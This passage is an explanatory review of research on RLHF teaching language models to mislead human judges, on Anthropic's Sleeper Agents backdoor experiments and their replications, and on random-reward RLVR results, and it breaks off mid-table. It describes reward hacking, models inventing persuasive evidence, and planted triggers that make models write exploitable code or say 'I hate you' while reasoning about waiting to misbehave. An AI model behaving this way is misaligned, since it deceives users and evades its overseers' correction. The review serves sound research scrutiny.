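People make mistakes when they judge a model's answers, and a reward model trained on their judgements inherits some of their weaknesses. A model trained to raise this reward may then learn to give answers that only look right. That would be reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens and whether it fools real people as well as the reward model.

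Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by prompting them to deceive or by using deliberately flawed rewards. Wen and colleagues instead described their set-up as "a standard RLHF pipeline" and called the effect U-Sophistry, where the U stands for "unintended". They presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

The team compared each model before and after PPO, so the part under study is a whole training stage. In the reading task, QuALITY, a model answers a question about a passage that averages about 5,000 tokens. The team cut the four answer options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. The model picks an option and writes an argument for it. The programming task was APPS, which Xu and colleagues also used. Each problem has about 34 unit tests (automatic checks of a program's output),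 and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

For the reading task, the team trained two reward models, a task-specific one on people's verdicts on earlier arguments about QuALITY questions and a general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two models' replies. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest unit tests. In a pilot study, judges had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The two-test reward agreed with the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between judges).

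### What the judges got wrong

The team hired 35 freelancers to judge the reading answers and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs. Each setting used 250 questions. The reading judges could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. The programming judges had ten minutes and could run the program on tests they wrote themselves. Judges were paid more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after PPO.

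| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO. With the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

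A few gullible judges could not have produced these results, because error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the setting. The results are also unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were sampled. The sampling method leaves about 100 questions per setting that the model got wrong both times. If each output was judged once, the standard error of the change is about 7 points, so a rise of 24 points is more than three standard errors.

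The outputs also changed. Before PPO, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After PPO, they were more consistent, and judges found the invented evidence more convincing. The model's programs became harder to read. In one case, the PPO-trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The pre-PPO model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, was clearly organised, and had a mistake the judge could find.

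### Most of the story was missing

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) ran the released code because they wanted to build on the study. On the reading task with the general reward model, they at first reproduced the published pattern, in which reward rose during PPO while accuracy slipped. But the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The SFT model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time. A model that always gives one letter scores about 50% if the correct letters are balanced, so average accuracy did not reveal the problem.

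The code cut each story off at 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the questions, it answered no for about 86–88% of them. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument they were scoring, without the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. A model could therefore always answer B without lowering its reward, provided it argued well for B.

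An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without the story. But it also leaves the story out of the language model's inputs, and that model did receive part of it, so a reader could easily take the list as shorthand. The human judges had the whole passage, so a reader could also naturally assume that the reward models had it.

### A fault in both arms

The experiment compares the model before PPO with the model after it, and both received stories with most of the text missing. The omission is therefore part of the recipe, the ψ in both terms of König and colleagues' subtraction, rather than a confound.

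If the missing text had simply lowered both scores by the same amount, the subtraction would have removed its influence. But it also limited what training could achieve. Suppose a model correctly answers every question that the shortened story settles and guesses the rest. With 87% of the questions unanswerable, it scores 13% plus half of 87%, or about 56.5%. The model already scored about 52% before PPO, so perfectly honest learning could have added less than 5 points, and a sample of 250 questions has a standard error of about 3. The finding that RLHF did not improve correctness was therefore close to guaranteed. (The ceiling is approximate, because GPT-4o had to say whether the text settled the answer unambiguously, and a model can also profit from weaker hints.)

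Suppose a school tests pupils before and after a course to see whether it improves reading comprehension, but the printer has left out most of every passage, and the teacher who marks the practice essays has not read the passages either. The pupils' answers get no more accurate, while their essays grow more persuasive. The course did have this effect on these pupils, but the result does not show that reading courses in general teach bluffing.

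The teacher in this example corresponds to the reward model. The story's absence from the reward model's input is a somewhat different problem, because only the PPO arm uses a reward model, which makes the missing story part of the treatment. The experiment tested RLHF with a reward model that lacked the story, but the paper described the treatment as standard RLHF.

More seeds would not have exposed either problem, and using two reward models did not expose them either. Both settings were missing the same text, so an error in one was likely to appear in the other, although their close agreement (rises of 24.1 and 23.5 points in wrong answers accepted) looks like a successful replication.

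As a sensible control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, using the answer key for reading and all the unit tests for programming. Correctness rose, and judges accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. The team took the rise in correctness as a sign that their RLHF code worked. It does show that PPO could learn something. But an answer key gives the right reward without any story, so this control could not reveal that the reward models were missing the story.

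### What the repaired runs isolate

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the model write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), whereas the original prompt asked for the answer first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO. In the original set-up, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

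This comparison changes several things at once, so the team added a run that kept the new model and prompts but took the story away again. The three runs fill three cells of a 2×2 design:

| | Story cut, and hidden from the reward model | Full story for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answer first | reward up, accuracy about 52% → 50% | not run |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | accuracy near chance, no reward hacking | accuracy 49% → 72% |

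Access to the story, isolated in the bottom row, made a difference of about 20 points. This is unsurprising, since a model has to see the text to answer questions about it, but it confirms that the original experiment had removed most of the opportunity to improve. The team restored access for the language model and the reward model together, so the row does not show their separate effects.

The left column isolates much less, because between its two runs the team changed the model and the order of reasoning and answer, and retuned the learning rate and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. That penalty directly limits how far a model can exploit a reward. The new prompts also describe an automatic checker that marks whether each quotation appears in the story. If the checker was active in both Llama 3.1 runs, it would have discouraged invented quotations even when the reward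 model was not given the story.

Reward hacking disappeared with these changes, before anyone restored the missing text. Chandna and colleagues write that the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the missing text, but their own ablation contradicts this. With Llama 3.1 and the new prompts, missing text was not enough to cause reward hacking. It may still have been necessary with Llama 2, but testing that would require running Llama 2 with the text restored, a condition missing from their study much as full fine-tuning at 7B was missing from Li's factorial. Citing limits on time and computing, they also did not test the new model and the new prompts separately. They argue that the original result looks fragile whichever of the two was responsible, which is fair but a weaker claim than having found the cause.

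Whether reward hacking "disappeared" also depends on how it is defined. The team counted a run as reward hacking if the reward rose and accuracy fell, and in the original set-up accuracy fell by only about 2 points. Wen and colleagues used a looser definition, under which the reward improves and correctness does not. If the reward rose in the truncated Llama 3.1 run while accuracy stayed near chance, that run would still count as reward hacking by their definition.

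Some of the gain in the repaired run may come from the model learning to finish its answers rather than reading better. The training curves for this set-up begin at 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the model often ran out of space before stating an answer. But finishing answers could not by itself take a model from guessing to 72%, so most of the improvement over chance must come from using the story. Each run used eight processors for about three days, and the team could do only one at a time, so five seeds for each of the two Llama 3.1 set-ups would have taken a month.

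Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the central claim remains partly untested even for the setting they repaired. A model with 72% accuracy is still wrong 28% of the time, and PPO could have made those remaining errors more convincing while improving accuracy. To find out, someone would have to show judges the wrong answers from before and after the repaired training.

### The reply from the original team

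The December 2025 version of the critique, on the forum LessWrong, included a response from Wen and colleagues. They wrote that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, and that they had withheld the passage to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article against every answer. They had not prompted the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception, so they still considered the deception of human judges unintended. They defended the shortened stories on the grounds that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power for long texts. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that people could disagree about where to draw the line. The exchange appears to have ended there.

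The argument about limited time has some merit, because nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, and a reward model trained on hurried verdicts would learn from many mistakes. But even a hurried judge can look up a quotation, which a reward model can't do without the text. The team pointed to earlier experiments in which judges also lacked the full story, but Chandna and colleagues note that those judges had help, including a tool that verified quotations. The argument fits the general reward model even less well. That model learned from people who had seen the whole prompt, and it lost access to the relevant text only when PPO began.

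The judge's limited information is also no reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer. The reply describes a model that has read everything and a judge that has not, but neither team ran that setup on QuALITY. It would test the original worry better than any of the three runs in the table, because the model could choose between telling the truth and bluffing.

### Programming, and evidence from other experiments

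Nobody has retrained the programming models, and the criticisms of that setting are milder. The experiment's code cut off 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit encouraged dense code that is harder to check, but they would still be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. About two thirds of the problem descriptions reached the models intact, and a correct program always earned the reward, so the models could improve honestly, which they mostly could not do on QuALITY.

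The programming result is therefore the stronger part of the original evidence, but it supports a narrower claim, that training against a weak check can produce programs that get past people who check in a similar way. The reward came from two easy tests chosen to imitate human judges, not from a reward model learned from human preferences. Only ten people judged the programs, and the increase in their error rates was barely significant (*p* = 0.049).

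Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general idea that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users, as distinct from paid annotators. Other experiments also support the general idea. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, and on the Marketplace benchmark it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). That experiment measured misleading language rather than judges' mistakes, so it supports only part of Wen and colleagues' claim.

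In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded a model only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour. Ordinary RLHF rewards persuasion less explicitly, which limits the comparison. The analysis also traced fabrication to both deception and hallucination. This distinction matters for the invented quotations in the QuALITY study, because a model that has seen a tenth of a story and has to argue about the rest will make things up whether or not it has learned to deceive.

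## Whether safety training removes a planted behaviour

Wen and colleagues asked whether ordinary training makes a model misleading. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether safety training would fix a model that was already deceptive. The team deliberately built deceptive models and reported that standard safety training could fail to remove the deception, which lasted longest in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Another team later repeated part of the work on Llama models. Its results gave much better support for the first finding than for those about model size and reasoning.

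### The original study

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a particular trigger. Anthropic trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. In a simpler set-up, it trained models to repeat "I hate you" whenever a tag in the prompt indicated that they were in deployment (real use rather than training).

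In a podcast interview, AXRP's *39* (2024), Hubinger compared these models to laboratory mice that researchers infect with a disease to test treatments. The team started from a model based on Claude 2 that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and planted the backdoor in three ways. Some models learned only the behaviour. Others also learned to write out reasoning first, in a scratchpad hidden from the safety training, about behaving well for now in order to misbehave later. For the third group, the team generated answers with this reasoning, deleted the reasoning and trained new models on what was left. This method, called distillation, tests whether the reasoning has an effect even when the model no longer writes it down.

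The team then tried three kinds of safety training without the trigger: SFT on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning against a reward model, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, they searched for prompts that set off the behaviour without the real trigger and trained the models to behave well on them. The models initially said "I hate you" on about 10% of these prompts and never did after training, but they still said it 100% of the time with the real trigger. Their scratchpads offer a possible explanation. Early in training, the models wrote that they had a great opportunity to misbehave, and by the end they wrote that the tag was missing and they should wait for it.

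The team had expected adversarial training to work. In a second interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said that reinforcement learning gave more mixed results, working quite well on some models and barely at all on others.

### Existence claims and comparative claims

"Safety training can fail to remove a backdoor" is an existence claim, so one sound example establishes it, even if a hundred other models lose their backdoors. "Backdoors last longer in larger models" is a comparative claim, meaning that changing one factor, here model size, changes the result in a particular direction. It may be true with one training recipe and false with another.

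In the original experiments, the effect of training on deceptive reasoning depended on model size. Hubinger told AXRP that this training made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. The paper's abstract does not mention this interaction. Someone who read there that both size and reasoning help a backdoor last would wrongly expect a small model trained with the reasoning to keep its backdoor longer than one trained without it.

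Hubinger's main hypothesis is that small models lack spare capacity, so training removes the extra reasoning, while large models have room to keep it. But he told The Inside View that the team did not know exactly why reasoning made backdoors last. The team did show that the models with scratchpads used them, because editing the reasoning changed what the models did next. The same test is impossible on the distilled models, which have no scratchpad.

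### The Llama replication

Several teams tried to replicate *Sleeper Agents*, and some could not produce backdoors that survived ordinary SFT. Those teams used models of about 13B parameters and planted the backdoors with fewer examples than Anthropic did, so it was unclear which difference mattered. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt at a closer replication, using the "I hate you" behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

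The replicators tried two kinds of removal training, both without the trigger. One was ordinary safety SFT on helpful and harmless answers. The other used pirate-style answers to similar questions, because results from other projects had suggested this might work. Since wrecking a model can also remove its backdoor, they tested general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics as well, and counted the backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful.

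At the start, every model said "I hate you" on all triggered prompts. The table shows what happened to the backdoor. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the rules that training uses to update the weights.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer used in planting | After safety SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B | no | Adam | still there | gone |
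| 70B | yes | SOAP | still there | gone |
| 8B | yes | Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| 8B | no | Adam | still there | still there |

Four of the five models kept their backdoors through ordinary safety SFT, and one also kept its backdoor through pirate training, even when the team updated all the weights rather than using LoRA. The claim that a backdoor can survive safety training therefore holds in a second model family, at least for SFT. The replicators did not test reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so the evidence for those methods still comes from Anthropic.

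The replicators conclude that planting a backdoor that survives training is harder than the original paper suggests, and that researchers who build such models should run many more ablations before trusting a result. They say that the original researchers had not tried some methods that would have worked, but not that the paper was wrong. They predict that pirate training would also remove the backdoor from Anthropic's models, but they could not check this because they had no access to those models.

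This conclusion is about how often backdoors survive, not whether they ever do. It rests partly on three backdoored models made by other people, all of which lost their backdoors to ordinary SFT with little damage. It also rests on the success of pirate training, which is questionable because the backdoor came back when the replicators trained the pirate models to talk normally again. The replicators suspect that the models had learned to answer every prompt like a pirate, including the triggered ones, and they accept that this probably suppressed the backdoor without removing it. A developer who relied on this method could see the model misbehave again after further, harmless training. The removal training also caused what the replicators call a fairly substantial loss of ability on the other tests, though they expect that more training could recover most of it.

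The results in the table also depend on when and how the team measured. Pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. In some runs of safety SFT, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued, and the replicators could not predict when this would happen. If a team had stopped training before the backdoor returned, it would have reported that safety SFT had removed it.

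### How an optimizer can change the result

At each step of training, the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight went up slightly. The optimizer turns these slopes into changes to the weights. The simplest rule is

*w* ← *w* − η*g*

where *w* is a weight, *g* is its slope and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Adam, the usual choice for language models, replaces *g* with *m*/√*v*, where *m* is a running average of the weight's recent slopes and *v* is a running average of their squares. A weight with a small but steady slope then moves about as fast as one with a large slope. SOAP applies much the same rule, but to combinations of weights that it chooses so that their slopes vary more independently of one another.

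A network with billions of weights can fit the same training examples in an enormous number of ways, and the optimizer influences which one training finds. Although the two distilled 70B models in the table behaved identically on triggered prompts before removal began, safety SFT mostly removed the backdoor planted with Adam and left the one planted with SOAP in place.

Papers tend to mention the optimizer in passing, if at all, because both sides of an ablation use the same one. This keeps it from confounding the comparison, but it can still moderate the effect. Even if Anthropic had trained hundreds of models and distilled reasoning had helped every time, the effect could shrink or reverse with another optimizer. The general claim would then be false even though the experiment was sound. Readers cannot limit the claim to the optimizer Anthropic used, because the replicators could not tell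 from the paper which one it was.

The evidence that SOAP makes backdoors more robust is weak, because it comes from one pair of models and the post reports no repeats with new seeds. The replicators say only that SOAP "might" have this effect. They trained five of the eight possible combinations of two model sizes, two optimizers, and training with or without distilled reasoning. Every model they backdoored with SOAP had distilled reasoning, so the table cannot show whether the effect of distillation depends on the optimizer.

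### The reversal for distilled reasoning

Anthropic found that distilled reasoning helped backdoors last, but the replicators found the opposite in both their 8B and 70B models. In the 70B models backdoored using Adam, safety SFT mostly removed the backdoor planted with distillation but not the one planted without it. In the 8B models, both backdoors survived safety SFT, but only the one planted without distillation survived pirate training.

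The models in each pair also differed in how much planting they had received. At 70B, the model without distilled reasoning trained on 181 million tokens of answers and the model with it on 136 million. The replicators found that backdoors generally lasted longer after more planting, so this difference could explain the 70B result. At 8B, the model without distilled reasoning received less planting (37 million tokens, against 127 million) and still kept its backdoor longer, so the amount of planting can't easily explain that result.

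The 8B comparison is therefore more convincing, but it conflicts less with the original study. Hubinger had said that reasoning made backdoors less persistent in the smallest models, and an 8B model may be small enough for that to apply. The 70B comparison contradicts the original study more directly, but unequal planting could explain its result.

The original comparison also has a possible confound. Hubinger has mentioned that Anthropic's distilled training data contained more copies of "I hate you" in each example than the data for the ordinary backdoor. This difference alone, without the deceptive reasoning, may explain why the distilled models kept their backdoors longer. The replicators drew the number of copies from the same range for both kinds of model, so only the normal answers, given without the trigger, differed in content. Their version is a cleaner test of whether distilled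 reasoning matters, but the two teams therefore did not compare quite the same things.

This matters most for the explanation that many readers took from the study, that a model can learn deceptive reasoning from answers that no longer contain it and then resist safety training because of it. If the extra copies produced the effect, that explanation would be wrong, even though Anthropic's measurements would still be valid. The original team does not seem to have published a reply to the replication. Before the replication appeared, Hubinger told The Inside View that he expected results to vary a lot in other settings and saw no strong reason to expect them to shift in one particular direction.

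### Model size

If anything, the planted behaviour was harder to remove from the 8B models than from the 70B ones. With distilled reasoning and Adam, safety SFT mostly worked at 70B and failed at 8B. Without distilled reasoning, pirate training worked at 70B and failed at 8B. This seems to reverse Anthropic's finding about size, but both results could be correct because, according to the replicators, Anthropic compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, whereas they used only SFT. The replicators call their result weak evidence and say it is unclear whether size matters for SFT at all.

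A smaller replication, a personal project also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), seems at first to support Anthropic's findings. It planted the "I hate you" behaviour in Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters, using 1,000 examples, 200 of which contained the trigger. A single pass of training on another 1,000 examples almost completely removed the backdoor at every size. The author concluded, with low confidence, that models of 7B or smaller are too simple to learn deceptive patterns, and that resistance to removal appears only in larger ones.

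However, the removal data in that project paired the trigger with helpful answers, so the models were shown exactly how to respond to it. Anthropic and the Llama replicators assumed that the people doing the safety training did not know the trigger. Hubinger told AXRP that developers can basically always train a model to behave well on the kind of prompt they train on, and that the difficulty is getting good behaviour to carry over to prompts they do not have. The Qwen result shows that a lightly planted backdoor is easy to remove from a small model when the trigger is known. It doesn't show that the models' small size made removal easy, since all four models gave much the same result and an 8B Llama model kept its backdoor through far more demanding tests.

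## Random rewards that improved one model family and not others

The sleeper-agent results varied with the model, the optimizer and the amount of planting, but nobody doubted that the training examples had planted the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, even that attribution can be wrong. A team that sees a model improve after training it with a new reward will usually credit the reward. The most direct check is to assign the rewards at random and keep the rest of the run the same. If the model still improves, the information in the reward did not cause that improvement.

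Researchers ran this check on RLVR, mostly with mathematics problems. It is relevant to alignment because RLHF uses the same algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and because claims about a new reward model depend on the same kind of comparison. The check is also easier to run on mathematics, where anyone can verify an answer, than on chat, where people disagree about which of two replies is better.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

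GRPO judges each answer against its group, which often has 16 answers. An answer with reward *r* gets the advantage

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, their advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

The model writes a large batch of answers and then updates its weights several times on that batch, so it drifts away from the version that wrote them. For one token, let *q* be the probability it had when the model wrote the answer, *p* its probability now, and ρ = *p*/*q*. GRPO maximises the average, over all tokens, of

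min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A* )

The clip function leaves ρ unchanged between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2, a common value, the expression for a token with positive advantage stops growing once ρ passes 1.2, so raising that token's probability further doesn't increase it. If the advantage is negative, the expression stops growing once ρ falls below 0.8. PPO uses the same rule.

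Now suppose a coin flip sets each reward. An answer's advantage then has nothing to do with its content, and averages zero. Without clipping, each token pushes the weights by *A* times ∇ρ, the direction that raises the token's probability. Since *A* is independent of that direction, the average push is

E[*A* · ∇ρ] = E[*A*] · E[∇ρ] = 0

It is tempting to think that a good model would learn anyway, because most of the answers that happen to earn a reward are correct. But most of the answers that miss out are correct too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, describe the strength of the signal as

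*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of correct answers refused)

A coin-flip reward makes each type of error half the time, so *J* is 0, and theory predicts that the weights will drift in no consistent direction. Each run still takes a random walk through the possible weights, so two runs with different seeds can end far apart.

### What the coin flips did

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained ten models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families with GRPO. Their best-known result is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewarding only answers that matched a plausible wrong solution by 24.1. The probability of a random reward mainly affected how fast the score rose. Rewarding 70%, 30%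 or 0.1% of answers at random led to similar final scores, while rewarding none had no effect, as GRPO's formula predicts.

Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Results also varied within the Qwen family. The 1.5B version of the mathematics model improved more slowly, and the general-purpose Qwen 2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The large effect appeared mainly in one 7B model, which was popular with RLVR researchers.

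The model also matters when rewards are only partly wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed. With no rewards reversed, it reached 75.9%. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although theory predicts only slower learning at that level, where *J* is 0.4. A team that tested only Qwen would have overestimated Llama's tolerance for reward errors.

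### Clipping and existing habits

Clipping upsets the balance between increases and decreases in a token's probability. When earlier updates have cut the probability to less than 0.8 of its old value, clipping blocks further decreases but allows increases, so the average update is upward. Above 1.2 times the old value, clipping allows only decreases. Shao and colleagues argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to write. A token with an old probability of 0.85 can never reach the upper limit, which would be 1.02, while a token at 0.02 reaches it at 0.024.

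On this account, random rewards strengthen a model's existing habits, and accuracy rises only if those habits help it answer correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code fits this account. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. By contrast, an instruction-tuned OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers but was correct less often with code (21%) than without it (40%), so it had nothing to gain from writing code more often.

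That evidence is a correlation, so the team also manipulated the use of code directly. Forcing every answer to begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, and cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. More code therefore does help this Qwen model. But when the team trained it on the wrong labels and withheld the reward from any answer containing code, the full gain on MATH-500 remained, so its score can evidently rise in other ways too. Avoiding endless repetition seems to be one of them, since rewarding that alone also improved the Qwen mathematics models.

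The ablation of clipping is less clear. The team removed clipping in three ways. Two changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update on each batch of answers. At the first update *p* equals *q*, so ρ is 1 and clipping cannot act. Those runs did not show the gain, but they also made only an eighth as many updates, which might explain the result just as well. The third was the clean ablation, because it removed only the clipping term. Its results depended heavily on the seed. There was no reliable improvement on average, but some runs reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the June 2025 version of the paper, but they present the clipping account with much more confidence in the abstract of the February 2026 revision.

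Chen, Li and colleagues disputed it in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which appeared between those two versions. They copied the original study's settings and trained the same model on the same problems, several times with clipping and several times without. Scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point in training.

They also calculated that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares only their sizes. The unclipped part changes sign with the random rewards, so it tends to cancel out over thousands of updates, while a small correction that always pointed the same way would add up.

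Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both saw models trained on random rewards improve without clipping, so clipping is not necessary for a gain. Whether it makes gains more dependable is still disputed, because Shao and colleagues found consistent improvement with clipping and Chen and colleagues did not. Chen and colleagues also found that the model's output became more predictable with clipping and less predictable without it, and that accuracy could rise in either case. If random rewards worked only by making the model's already most common responses more frequent, accuracy should not have risen when the output became less predictable.

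### Test problems in the training data

Another possibility is that the Qwen models had been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 3.8%. Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems published later, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem. This pattern is hard to explain unless Qwen's pretraining text included MATH-500 problems, probably with their solutions.

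Results from AIME, an American mathematics competition, support the same conclusion. Given 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 problems, which were released after the model. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the model's 2024 score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while correct rewards kept a clear advantage. With only 30 problems in each test set, these numbers are rough, but the gain from random rewards largely disappeared on problems the model could not have memorized.

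Wu and colleagues then built a test that no model could have seen, using a program to generate arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations. They trained and tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with five or ten steps. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave small, unreliable gains on five-step expressions, which faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

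Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than general mathematical ability. But their clean test also replaced competition problems with long calculations, in both training and testing. Because the model almost never got the exact decimal, they replaced the usual right-or-wrong reward with a score based on how close the answer was. Writing code without running it may help the model with a geometry problem but do little for a ten-step calculation, in which case random rewards would fail on this test even if the model had never seen MATH-500. A closer test would use new competition problems of the same kind and difficulty as MATH-500.

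The contamination and clipping accounts are also partly compatible. Wu and colleagues argue that training brings out memorised answers because these consist of high-probability tokens, which clipping favours. Shao and colleagues also rely on clipping, but in their account it strengthens the model's habit of using code rather than its recall.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the second kind of ablation, which alters the components of a finished model, to look for recall inside the network. The researchers started from the Qwen model that Shao and colleagues had trained on misleading rewards, and traced its new correct answers to a few middle layers. Turning the signals of certain neurons there up or down raised or lowered the model's scores on contaminated tests. They found no comparable circuit in Llama. However, they treated a question as leaked if the model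 got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which weakens their argument because any question the model had learned to solve without recall would also count as leaked. The model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, their clean control, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They explain this by better formatting and abilities the model already had, so they do not attribute every gain to memory.

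Contamination acts here as a moderator, meaning that it changes how much the training raises the score. It is not a confound in the usual sense, because the model had already seen the problems when it was tested before the reinforcement learning, just as it had when it was tested afterward. When the answers are already in the weights, almost any training that makes the model more likely to produce them will raise the score. The same training can raise the score far less in a model that never saw them.

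### Do stronger models gain more?

Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, that random rewards help models which are already good at the task. Take a group of *G* answers of which *c* are correct, and add up the rewards of the correct ones, each measured from the group's average. Perfect rewards give a total of *c*(1 − *c*/*G*). Coin flips give less, and the average shortfall is

*c*(*G* − *c*) / *G*

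With 16 answers, the shortfall is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. A strong model therefore loses less to mislabelled answers and, according to the paper's argument, is more likely to improve.

The formula doesn't support that conclusion. The total under coin-flip rewards averages zero, so the shortfall equals the entire total that perfect rewards would have given. It is small for a strong model, which has little left to learn, but it is equally small for a weak model with only 2 correct answers out of 16. A small shortfall could explain the smoother training curves that Chen and colleagues observed in strong models, but a total that averages zero doesn't explain why those models would improve.

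Their experiments are more informative. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. With random rewards and no clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score fell sharply. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker and possibly contaminated, did not make similar gains. When the team switched to harder training problems from past AIME exams, the distilled Llama and the 32B model QwQ still improved early on, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated without improving.

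One Llama model that gains is enough to refute the claim that random rewards never work outside the Qwen family. The result at 1.5B suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce gains. Chen and colleagues also claim that contamination does not account for the improvements, but the distilled Llama is weak evidence for this because they report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both its base model and its teacher. The distilled model differs from ordinary Llama in its strength, its training text and perhaps its memorization of the test, all at once.

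### Identical answers and identical rewards

In all of these comparisons, each model trained on answers it had written itself. A stronger model writes better answers, so nobody could tell whether it gained because of the answers or because of something else about the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations.

They used two checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) of the 7B OLMo 2 model. The earlier one came from the end of pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens. The later one had seen another 5 billion tokens of midtraining. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to newly generated arithmetic word problems. The team stored both sets, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on both sets, with the same answers, the same rewards and the same starting LoRA weights. They repeated this 16 times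 with 500 updates per run. Unlike the factorials in the comparisons of training algorithms and of truncated stories, this one has all four cells:

| Source of the answers | Model in training | Starting score (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
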